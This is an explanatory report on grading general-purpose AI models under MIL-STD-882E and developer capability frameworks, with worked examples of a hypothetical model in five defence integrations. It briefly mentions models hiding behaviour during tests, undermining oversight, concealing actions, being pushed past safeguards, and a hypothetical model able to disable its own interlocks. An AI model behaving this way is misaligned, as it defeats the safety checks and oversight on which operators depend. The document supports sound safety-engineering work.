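# Assigning safety criticality to general-purpose AI models used in many different systems

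## How defence standards grade software, and what a general-purpose model changes

A safety criticality grade is a rank used to set how much analysis and testing a piece of software needs before people depend on it. Defence organisations grade the software in weapons, vehicles and test facilities. They base each grade on the software's job in one particular system, considering how bad the worst accident could be and how much power the software has to cause it. A general-purpose model is a trained AI model, such as a large language model, that people can use for many tasks its maker did not specify, so it has no such job until someone uses it in a system.

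In September 2026 the Air Force Personnel Center reported that the US War Department (the name the Department of Defense now uses) had added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its GenAI.mil service, alongside Google's Gemini. Suppose that several programmes want to build one of these models into their own systems. One wants it to help draft letters, and another wants it to turn spoken orders into commands for a crane that loads munitions. A manager asks a safety engineer for the model's criticality grade, but the table in the engineer's standard has no row for a model.

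The provider is the organisation that trains the model and supplies it to others. The integrator is the organisation that builds the model into a particular system and decides what it may do there. An integration is one model version in one system, together with its prompts, data, tools, permissions, users and surroundings. The letter tool and the crane are separate integrations, even if the same copy of the model serves both.

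### Mishaps and their severity

The US Department of Defense's standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. For example, a frayed crane cable is a hazard, and the load falling is a mishap. The standard sorts severity, the size of a mishap's potential consequences, into four categories.

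| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more working days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
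| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A mishap needs to meet only one entry in a row to fall in that category, so one that hurts nobody but destroys $10 million of equipment is catastrophic. Engineers call a function or item safety-critical if its mishap falls in the top two categories and safety-related if it falls in the bottom two. "Safety-significant" covers both. If a mishap could have several outcomes, the analyst has to pick one to assess. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, instructs its staff always to assess the worst credible outcome (*The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program*, 2026).

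### How much authority the software has

The second factor is the software control category. The Department of Defense defines it as a rank for a software function's autonomy, command authority and redundant fault tolerance "in context with its system behavior". That last phrase is the most important part of the definition for a general-purpose model, because it means that a program has no category until an engineer assigns one to a function it performs within a system.

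There are five categories. Several of them have two limbs, one for software that commands hardware and one for software that only informs people.

| Control category | Software that commands | Software that informs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no assured way for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in before the mishap | (no separate case) |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in | Displays information on which an operator must act at once, in a predetermined way, to prevent or control a mishap |
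| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that an operator or another controller must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each defined hazardous condition | Supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several redundant, independent protections behind it |
| 4 Influential | (no separate case) | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, where avoiding a mishap requires no action from the operator |
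| 5 No safety impact | Has no authority over safety-significant hardware | Neither supplies nor passes on safety-significant or time-sensitive information |

As the right-hand column shows, a language model that only writes text can still contribute to harm. Its text can reach category 2, the second-highest level of authority, if an operator must act on it immediately and a wrong or late message would let the mishap happen. Category 5 excludes even software that only carries safety-significant messages from one place to another, so a model that makes no decisions and only translates or condenses warning notices does not qualify.

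The department's notes to the table describe category 1 as including complex software with interacting parallel processors and multiple interfaces, and category 2 as including moderately complex software with no parallel processing or few interfaces. Large language models run on many processors in parallel, so a strict reader could put any model that controls hardware into category 1, regardless of the safeguards around it. Both notes use the word "includes", which allows a milder reading, and the main wording of each category depends on whether something independent can intervene in time. The milder reading seems better, but an engineer who adopts it should record why.

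### From two ranks to one index

The engineer then looks up the two ranks in a table to find the software criticality index, which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
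| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index requires a level of rigour, meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for enough confidence that a function will perform as required. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no safety work, but only after safety engineers have assessed the function and judged that safety does not depend on it, so even the letter tool needs this assessment.

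If a function's failure could kill someone, the potential mishap is catastrophic. When an operator must confirm each command and redundant protections cover every listed hazard, the function is in category 3 and its index is 2. If the operator's confirmation is removed and only an independent cut-off has time to act, the index becomes 1.

The index in the catastrophic column runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 from top to bottom. The worst mishap is the same in every row, so the software's authority alone moves the function from the heaviest workload (1) to none (5). In the marginal column, the index is never stricter than 3, even for software that nobody can stop. The grade therefore depends on both severity and authority, and a person who knows only one can say rather little about it.

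Programmes may adapt these tables with formal approval. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's rules of May 2026 use the same twenty cells but letter the control categories A to E. They also combine the levels of work into three. This makes one requirement stricter, because a function at index 2 needs code analysis, as a function at index 1 does. Software in the lowest control category still needs a written statement that it has no safety impact.

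### Why the grade leaves out failure probability

MIL-STD-882E has another table for risk in general, which combines severity with the probability of the mishap. The probability levels run from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a further level for hazards that the designers have eliminated. An engineer can often estimate the probability for a valve, because there are records of many similar valves wearing out in service.

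Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause failures whenever certain inputs arrive, so how often it fails depends on the inputs the surrounding system supplies. The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data because, it says, software is generally specific to its application and its reliability cannot be estimated as hardware's is. It therefore uses the software's degree of control in place of probability.

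The index sets how thoroughly a programme must look for faults, but does not predict how often they will occur. The department warns that the criticality table resembles the risk table but "is not an assessment of risk". The results of the required work are used later in the risk assessment, and a programme that skips the work must record a risk level corresponding to its index.

The argument about historical data still applies to a popular language model, even though its provider may have seen an enormous number of requests. Those requests were for letters, computer code and homework, so they could yield a failure rate for that mixture of tasks, but not for interpreting a crane driver's shouted orders on a wet quay. For a general-purpose model, the department's remark that software is specific to its application applies to the model's integration into a particular system.

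### The state of the standard on AI

The current edition is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, which the department issued on 27 September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the change added a definition of civilian harm, added rules on reducing such harm to the requirements a programme must identify, and made smaller edits to update the text and make it easier to read. The 2012 figures still hold, since Hales lists no change to the severity, control or criticality tables, and the Arnold complex cites the Change 1 edition beside a copy of the criticality table that matches the 2012 version.

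Change 1 added no guidance on AI. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a conference talk that gave the speaker's own views, described an earlier attempt to add some. The Air Force's materiel command drafted a revision F in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The letter explained that hazard analysis for software had long been based on the assumption that software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The drafters planned to add an AI criticality index alongside the software one. According to Green, the index and its underlying categories were unfinished.

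No revision F appears in the public record. A joint working group, chartered in September 2021, had to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or adopt a standard from outside government. As Hales recounted, the group identified 31 outside standards, found only one plausible replacement, and rejected it in December 2022. According to a briefing by two Pentagon engineering officials, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), the group's technical members had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The officials still described revision F as conditional on a recommendation from the working group and approval by the Defense Standardization Council, with a revision G as a possible next step. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed Change 1 as the most current edition.

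Some engineers have tried to fill the gap by specifying the development work, leaving the grade unchanged. Green summarised guidelines by Bruce Nagy, of the Navy's weapons division at China Lake, which set out fourteen tasks for the developers of an AI function. The tasks run from requirements through architecture, algorithm design and code to testing, and the confidence that a project needs determines which of them apply. Nagy's example is a pair of autonomous delivery robots and a set of route planners, each with a stated purpose that a developer can check it against. Such guidance would help the crane programme a good deal, but it would not settle what grade the engineer should give a model that several programmes share.

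### What the method takes for granted

The software part of MIL-STD-882E developed from weapons work. According to the conference briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), it is based on established practice in a 2010 joint-services handbook and a NATO publication on munitions software. Engineers in that field usually know which weapon a program is for, so the method assumes a defined function, a defined system and a list of mishaps that they can complete.

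The function has to be identified first because the control category and the level of rigour both attach to it. The Department of Defense describes a safety-critical function as one whose failure or incorrect operation leads directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap. To judge whether operation is incorrect, someone must first specify what is correct. The provider of a language model can train it to follow instructions, but doesn't decide which orders a munitions crane should obey, or what should happen when two people shout orders at the same time. Until the integrator settles those questions in the crane's requirements, the model has a capability but no function that can be graded.

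A defined system is necessary because the software's authority depends on what surrounds it. The standard defines a system as including hardware, software, facilities, personnel and data, organised to perform "a designated function within a stated environment with specified results". If the crane moves slowly and an independent switch stops it before the load can swing over people, the model's function may be in category 2. On a faster crane without the switch, it is in category 1. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) are identical in both cases, and its prompt might be too, so inspecting the model would not reveal which crane it controls.

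The department already accepts that authority can shift in this way. It advises programmes to re-evaluate every control category when older software becomes part of a larger group of systems, and to examine the interfaces between the old functions and their new surroundings. This advice concerns software that began with a definite function, and it applies even more strongly to a general-purpose model, which had none.

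The severity of an error also depends on the system in which the model is used. Swapping two digits in the torque setting for a rotor bolt can bring down a helicopter, while the same error in a catering order cannot. Only the integrator knows which of the two documents the model is writing.

That leaves the list of mishaps. To identify hazards, the department requires a systematic analysis of hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), intended use and operating environment, over the whole life of the system. Nobody can prove such a list complete, and the department expects reports from the field to reveal new hazards. For the crane, though, the task is bounded. The analysts know what the crane can lift, how far it can reach and who works underneath, and they can go through its modes of operation one at a time. An analysis of the model by itself has no stopping point, because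 each new integrator adds new mishaps to the list. The other rank also depends on this list. Category 3 depends on protection against "each defined hazardous condition", so an engineer who cannot list the conditions cannot claim the category.

The engineer could assume the worst case, a death that nobody can prevent, and give every general-purpose model an index of 1. The letter programme would then have to analyse requirements, architecture, design and code for a tool that endangers nobody. The crane programme would learn nothing about its own hazards, because the index would be the same for every user. A uniform index would defeat the purpose of the table, which is to direct effort to where it is needed.

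The same difficulty arises under the United Kingdom's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the contractor to provide a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. If a model does not yet have an application or an environment, the contractor has nothing definite to argue about.

### Where the grade could go

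The engineer has three options. The first is to grade each integration, so that the crane and the letter tool receive separate indices from the table and the model itself receives none. The second is to grade the model by what it can do, much as some AI developers tie stronger safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in their own policies. The third is to grade the model in advance as a component for a set of assumed uses, and to require each integrator to show that its use falls within them.

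## Grading each integration by its function, authority and worst outcome

The case for grading each integration separately comes from system safety, the discipline behind MIL-STD-882E. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) follows Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, in treating safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, working procedures and surroundings. A model can be reliable or unreliable on its own, but whether it is safe depends on what people and machines do with its output.

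Dobbe gives examples of how a system can be reliable without being safe, or safe despite an unreliable component. An accurate facial recognition system can do grave harm if its owner uses it against a particular group of people. Weather models for aviation are sometimes wrong, but a flight can still be safe because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. The weather example is more useful for grading a language model, since no provider can promise a model that never makes mistakes.

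Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose models have too many possible applications for anyone to assess their risk in general. Similarly, aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars, which is a description of the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work properly. Developers write it before they assess the risks. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, so the description has to specify the roads and weather.

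Khlaaf calls for a separate assessment of each intended use of a general-purpose model, because the same risk may have different causes and consequences in different uses. Her paper dates from March 2023 and reached a preprint server in June 2026. Its examples include GPT-3 and Bard. Newer models can do more, which adds to the applications that worried her.

### The procedure

*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, gives US defence programmes detailed instructions for grading software. Its central step is a functional hazard analysis, a table that lists a system's functions, the ways each could fail and the consequences of each failure. The guide covers conventional software, but with a few additions its steps also suit a language model.

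1. Draw the boundary of the system. Write down the equipment, people, data and surroundings that the integration involves. Khlaaf's version of the operational design domain works as a checklist here. It covers the application, the people and their roles, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics such as age or disability that the law protects, and the assets at stake. Users belong inside the boundary. Dobbe criticises the *International AI Safety Report* for defining a system as models plus components such as interfaces and content filters, because that definition leaves out the person at the screen.

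2. List the functions that the model performs. The guide tells analysts to list what they think the system can or should do, then compare this with the functions in its specification and reconcile the two lists. It warns that off-the-shelf components often contain undocumented functions, and a language model is an extreme case of this. Analysts should also list the things the system must never do, so that the designers can show either that it is incapable of them or that something blocks them.

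3. Trace each output to an action. Follow the text or command until a person acts on it or a machine moves. The guide maps each function to the software modules that carry it out. That helps little inside a language model, because the same weights produce every answer, so the analyst has to follow the path outwards from the output.

4. Find the worst credible mishap. For each function, ask what happens if it does not occur, if it gives a wrong or partial result, if it occurs out of sequence and if it occurs at the wrong time. The function takes the worst severity among the answers. The guide uses unmitigated severity, meaning the harm that would follow without any protections. A protective device counts later, in the control category, and an analyst who also used it to reduce the severity would be counting it twice.

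5. Determine who or what can intervene, and how much time they have. Start by assuming that the model has just produced its worst output at the worst moment. There is a precedent for this pessimism in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures. As a briefing published by the NDIA (the National Defense Industrial Association) explains, the US services' joint handbook makes analysts give a software error a probability of one if they have no analysis to support a lower figure. Then compare the time from the output to the harm with the time a person or device needs to notice, decide and act.

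6. Read the index from the criticality table. If two control categories both seem arguable, look up both. Sometimes they give the same index and there is no need to settle the argument.

7. Record an index for each function, together with the model version, prompts, data sources, tools and permissions, and the reason for every category. The guide already requires an index for each function and an analysis that stays current as the design changes. The model version and permissions need recording because a provider can replace the weights, and an administrator can widen the permissions, without touching the integrator's code.

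Step 5 is easy to satisfy on paper by naming a person. Khlaaf lists nine roles a human may have in an AI system, including correcting errors, adding resilience and being accountable. Someone who is only accountable will take the blame after a mishap but cannot prevent it, so that role should not lower the control category.

One integration often has several functions with different indices. In conventional software, designers can put the critical functions in separate modules and concentrate their work there, but engineers cannot reliably separate functions this way within a language model's weights. If a model performs an index 2 function and an index 4 function through the same interface, the evidence for the model has to meet the requirements for index 2, unless software outside the model separates the two functions.

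### One model in five integrations

In a hypothetical example, five parts of a defence ministry build a language model called Larch, version 4, into their own systems. All five use the same weights, and the model can also read images.

| Integration | Worst credible mishap | Severity category | Control category | Index | What could change the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting office letters | None that injures anyone or damages anything | None applies | 5 | 5 | Drafting safety notices: 3 or stricter |
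| Answering aircraft technicians' questions | A part fails in flight and the crew dies | 1 | 3 | 2 | Only one check afterwards: 1 |
| Ranking ward alarms | A patient dies while nurses attend to someone else | 1 | 2 | 1 | Bedside alarms that nurses still answer: 2 |
| Commanding fuel valves | A spill ignites and kills workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | Interlocks that act only after a valve opens: 1 |
| Steering a cargo vehicle | The vehicle kills a pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 1 | A small, slow vehicle with an independent brake: 2 |

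**Office letters.** Staff ask Larch for a draft, read it and send it from their own accounts. Larch cannot send anything itself. A bad draft could embarrass the ministry but would not injure anyone, so the function is in category 5 and its index is 5.

The grade becomes doubtful if the office also issues safety notices. A notice that squadrons must inspect a cracked part is safety-significant information, so category 5 no longer applies. If a mistake in the draft could leave the part in service, the severity is catastrophic, and even category 4, the least strict category remaining, gives an index of 3. The simplest remedy is to draft such notices without the tool.

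An index of 5 also leaves some harms unexamined. Khlaaf's severity scale is broader than the one in MIL-STD-882E and places discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm in its second-highest category. A letter tool that treated some applicants worse than others could rank high on her scale and still have an index of 5 under the standard.

**Aircraft technicians.** A technician asks for the torque setting of a rotor bolt and Larch gives a number. If the number is wrong, the bolt could fail in flight and kill the crew. Category 4 does not fit this use, because it is for information where avoiding a mishap requires no action from the operator, and here somebody has to catch the wrong number. The programme may still want category 4, which would give an index of 3, because the tool only informs people.

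Category 3 fits better if several independent protections would catch a wrong answer. If an inspector checks the bolt against the manual without seeing Larch's answer, and a ground test would then reveal a loose bolt, the index is 2. If the inspector is the only protection, the cautious choice is category 2, with an index of 1. If the inspector also asks Larch for the number, there is no independent check.

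The same tool answers questions about cabin reading lights, where the worst credible mishap might be a burn that makes someone miss a day of work. That severity is marginal, so the index is 4 in both category 3 and category 4. But users type questions about lights and rotor bolts into the same text box, so the evidence for the model still has to satisfy index 2.

**Ward alarms.** Larch ranks the alarms from monitors at twenty beds in a military hospital, and the nurses respond to the top one first. If it ranks an alarm for a stopped heart below one for a loose sensor, a patient may die. This use fits the second part of the definition of category 2 because the nurses must act at once on what Larch displays. Although Larch only sorts a list, the index is 1, the same as for the cargo vehicle.

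The hospital could object that each bedside monitor still sounds its own alarm. If these alarms and a separate central display provide redundant, independent protection, the function moves to category 3 and the index to 2. This depends on nurses answering the bedside alarms, but a ward that bought a ranking tool probably had more alarms than its staff could answer.

The hospital would need to observe the ward at work, because written procedures can be misleading. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care. The official procedure required a written prescription before nurses gave a drug, but in emergencies they might have to give it before the doctor had written one.

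Larch reads transfer orders at a fuel depot and requests valve movements. A conventional controller must approve each request before a valve moves, and redundant, independent devices protect against every hazard on the depot's list. Larch therefore issues commands that another controller must complete, which puts the function in category 3 with an index of 2. If Larch opened the valves directly and a float switch closed them when a tank was nearly full, the function would be in category 2 with an index of 1. "Behind interlocks" could describe either design, so the analyst has to find out whether the interlock completes the command or only interrupts it.

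**Cargo vehicle.** Larch interprets camera images and steers an unmanned truck along a road that pedestrians also use. A wrong command may lead to a collision in less than a second, so nobody can step in. The function is in category 1 and the index is 1. An independent emergency brake with enough time to act would move the function to category 2, but the index would stay at 1 because the worst outcome would still be catastrophic. Combining the brake with a vehicle too small and slow to kill anyone would reduce the criticality to index 2 if the worst credible injury were then a permanent partial disability.

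This truck is also more automated than one military safety office expects. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* sorts AI systems by their degree of automation for the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command. Her office expects requests to field systems up to the level at which a human can still override the AI's decisions.

With identical weights, the five integrations have indices of 5, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The reading-light questions would have an index of 4 if they had their own tool.

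### Finding actions that are unsafe in context

A functional hazard analysis mostly covers how a function could fail. System-theoretic process analysis also covers cases where everything works as designed and the result is still dangerous. Mutuel describes four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each process and what feedback comes back. Next, they identify unsafe control actions, commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Finally, they work out why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

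A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the fuel depot has an example of each:

- Nobody gives the command when the situation requires it. A tank is full and Larch does not request that the inlet valve close.
- Giving the command causes the hazard. Larch requests an open valve while a maintenance crew is working on the pipe.
- The command comes too early, too late or out of sequence. Larch requests an open outlet before the receiving tank is ready.
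- A continuing command lasts too long or stops too soon. Larch keeps a valve open after the ordered quantity has passed through.

The context matters because a valve request may be mechanically correct and still cause a disaster. Suppose a clerk orders diesel for "tank 7" on a form printed before the depot renumbered its tanks. Larch requests the valves for tank 7, the controller confirms that the tank has room and accepts the request, and diesel flows into a tank of jet fuel. No component has failed, but the interlocks were designed to prevent overfilling and high pressure, not the mixing of fuels.

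The analysts would work backwards from the mixed fuel and find the old form, the missing feedback about what each tank contains, and perhaps a prompt with an outdated tank list. They could then require the controller to compare the fuel type with the tank's contents before it approves a request, and they could write a test that uses an old order form. They would also have to reconsider the grade, because category 3 requires protection against each defined hazardous condition and this condition had no protection.

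Mutuel reports that the Army used the method on its future vertical lift aircraft, where it revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that covered several engineering disciplines. She says its success depends on the complexity of the problem and on having a team that represents operators, maintainers, engineers and trainers. In her briefing, she warns that existing hazard analyses may be poorly suited to AI systems whose uses are flexible or uncertain, and calls the newer method "not a complete solution". The method produces requirements and tests but not a grade, so the engineer still needs the criticality table. It is most useful in steps 3 to 5, where an analyst who thinks only about broken parts would miss the tank numbers.

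### When nobody can list the functions

People can type anything into an open-ended assistant, so nobody can finish the list in step 2. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026) describes a real example, GenAI.mil, which offers approved commercial models to military and civilian staff. Staff can upload documents, query live data on procurement, logistics and component failures, and use a tool called Agent Designer to build their own assistants by describing a task in plain English.

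Olness imagines an assistant that checks a contractor's proposal against an environmental testing standard, looks up the contractor's record of failed parts and writes a risk report. If the part is for a helicopter, an error in the report could contribute to a weak part entering service. A safety engineer who graded GenAI.mil on the day it opened could not have listed this function.

One response is for the integrator to replace the text box with a fixed set of tasks and grade each one. The technicians' tool, for instance, could accept only a part number and return the matching page of the manual. This makes the table usable again but removes much of the flexibility people wanted from the assistant.

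Ordinary software has to enforce the restriction, because an instruction in the prompt is too weak. Habli and colleagues cite a government evaluation in which testers got an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to assist with potentially harmful requests despite its safeguards.

The integrator could instead grade the assistant by the most dangerous action its permissions allow, since the permissions can be listed in full even if the functions cannot. An assistant that can open fuel valves would get the valve controller's index, even if people mostly asked it for stock reports. On GenAI.mil, an assistant inherits the data permissions of the person using it, so the integrator would have to grade it for the user with the widest access.

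Grading an integration by its permissions works well for commands but badly for text, because permissions limit only what the software can do by itself, not what people do after reading its output. An assistant that can only read data would get a light grade, yet a technician may still tighten a bolt to the wrong torque because of its answer.

The easiest response is to forbid safety-related use and claim an index of 5, but the claim is true only if people obey the rule. Olness says that full accountability for engineering decisions remains with the human user, and tells users to check the assistant's citations, compare its summaries with the source data and arrange peer review. Accountability alone could not stop an error before it did harm, but these checks could. An integrator who relies on a ban should therefore block obvious safety questions and read samples of the remaining requests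 to see whether people are complying.

The best course for a service like GenAI.mil is probably to ban safety-related use of the open text box, give staff who do safety work separate tools with restricted functions, and grade any assistant that can send commands by its most dangerous permission. This requires building and maintaining more tools, but it lets an engineer check the basis for each grade.

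### Is "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron?

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. If safety belongs only to whole systems, this is true but uninformative, because the same holds for every component. "Safe bolt" would also be an oxymoron, and calling the model unsafe would make equally little sense.

A system containing a general-purpose model can be safe, although a reader could take the phrase to mean otherwise. The letter tool is one example. The fuel depot may be another, since properly designed interlocks would keep it safe when Larch is wrong, just as trained pilots keep a flight safe when the forecast is wrong. Dobbe's position is more qualified than his slogan. He asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers "In some ways, yes". He suggests that simpler models may be the more logical choice in many safety-critical settings,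 and he allows for limits and interventions where people use general-purpose ones.

Dobbe's best argument is that generative AI is the extreme case of what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical limits that restrain a bridge or an engine, so its complexity tends to grow until nobody understands what it should or should not do.

Engineers gain confidence in conventional software through static analysis (examining code without running it), formal verification (mathematical proof) and comprehensive testing, but Khlaaf says these techniques do not carry over to trained models. Designers decide how a model learns, but that does not tell them what it will learn. The ward and the truck, both at index 1, may therefore need design and code analysis that nobody yet knows how to do for Larch. If so, their programmes would have to reduce Larch's authority or use something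 simpler. Dobbe's claim is close to right for index 1 but wrong for index 5.

Habli and colleagues agree that safety depends on context, but they want the model examined before its context is known. They point out that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are a concern in any setting. They ask for high confidence that the model does not exhibit these behaviours, though they would not label the behaviours safe or unsafe. They also ask for a safety assessment as soon as the deployment is defined. In their structure, the argument about a general-purpose model is part of a larger argument about the system.

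This is a fair correction to integration grading. If Larch behaved differently in testing than in service, test results from the depot, the ward and the workshop would all be unreliable, however carefully each team had chosen its categories. An integration's grade also cannot cover harms that arise outside its listed functions.

### How the grading goes wrong

A language model can gain a function when a user types a new kind of request, without the requested and approved code change that conventional software usually needs. The letter office might start by drafting invitations and be drafting safety notices a few months later. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities tell programmes to update the analysis as changes pass through configuration control, the formal process for approving them, but a new habit among the staff never enters that process. The integrator therefore needs to review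 the requests people make and name someone who must approve each new kind of use.

Permissions can also grow after the analysis. The depot's analysts assumed that Larch could only request valve movements. During a refit, an administrator saves time by giving Larch's account an engineer's rights, which include changing the interlock settings. Larch can now switch off its own safeguards, so the function moves from category 3 to category 1 and the index from 2 to 1, although the weights and prompt have not changed. To catch this, the integrator should compare the recorded permissions with those on the live system, because the design document will still show the old ones.

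Analysts can underrate severity when they consider only typical use, because how often a question is asked doesn't affect how much harm a wrong answer could do. If 990 of the technicians' last 1,000 questions were about cabin fittings and ten were about rotor bolts, the team may rate the tool's worst mishap as marginal and settle on an index of 4. But the rotor bolt questions make the severity catastrophic and the index 2.

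Analysts can also overstate the worst outcome. With enough imagination, someone can connect almost any letter to a death, and if every such story counted, the letter tool would need nearly as much work as the truck. The word "credible" is meant to exclude far-fetched stories, but applying it takes judgement. The analyst should write out the chain of events from the model's output to the harm, so that a second engineer can dispute a particular link.

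## Grading the model by what it is capable of

An integrator can grade Larch's work at the fuel depot because it knows what the depot does and who works there, but a provider has to decide whether to release a model before most of its uses exist. Several large AI developers therefore first choose a few severe harms, then test whether the model would make any of them much easier to cause. Some laws use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for this ability.

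### From a severe harm to a grade

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a full example for biological weapons. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI starts with a severe biological attack and asks what prevents most people from carrying one out. It hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, including knowledge that nobody writes down. It therefore sets a capability threshold, called High, at the point where a model can meaningfully help novices create a known threat.

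Asking novices to make a weapon with a model's help would be unsafe, so OpenAI relies largely on related laboratory problems and sets an indicative score for each test. On one set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the indicative score at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get, and Astra scored 55.78%.

Safety training can lower these scores, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. On a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, against a mark of 80%. Astra finished above the mark on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

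The last step is to attach safeguards to the grade. Some protect the weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without restrictions. Others govern release, including training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and deciding who may use which version.

In MIL-STD-882E terms, the provider fixes the severity near the top of the scale and grades the model's ability to contribute to the harm. The provider doesn't consider the software's authority over a particular machine, since it doesn't know which machines the model will control.

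### The levels in three frameworks

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to do the research that produces better AI). The levels that matter for safeguards are High and Critical.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separate thresholds for different threats. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The policy also covers systems that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and misaligned systems, whose actions depart from what their developers intended. The threshold for misaligned systems applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal what they do. Reliance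 and access depend on how people use a model, so even this policy does not grade by capability alone.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk unless the developer adds protections. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes an early version with levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One set of protections secures the model's weights. The other governs deployment in four steps, the lowest being safety training and filters and the highest being to prevent all access to the capability. Preventing all access remains an open research problem.

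In biology, all three developers distinguish known weapons from new ones.

| Framework | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps novices to create a known severe threat | Critical: helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | CB-2: can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon |
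| Google DeepMind, early version | Lets non-experts develop a known threat easily | Lets experts develop a new threat |

A label's definition can change while its name stays the same. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy reworded CB-2. The wording changed from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a record that a model is below CB-2 should still include the policy version.

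Anthropic has also put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds since version 3.0, which it adopted in February 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier system card, describes a shift towards overall judgements of risk and regular reports that cover all the company's models.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the grade on 1 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

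A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened (specially defended) critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI began with benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, but the company suspected that Astra had memorized some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

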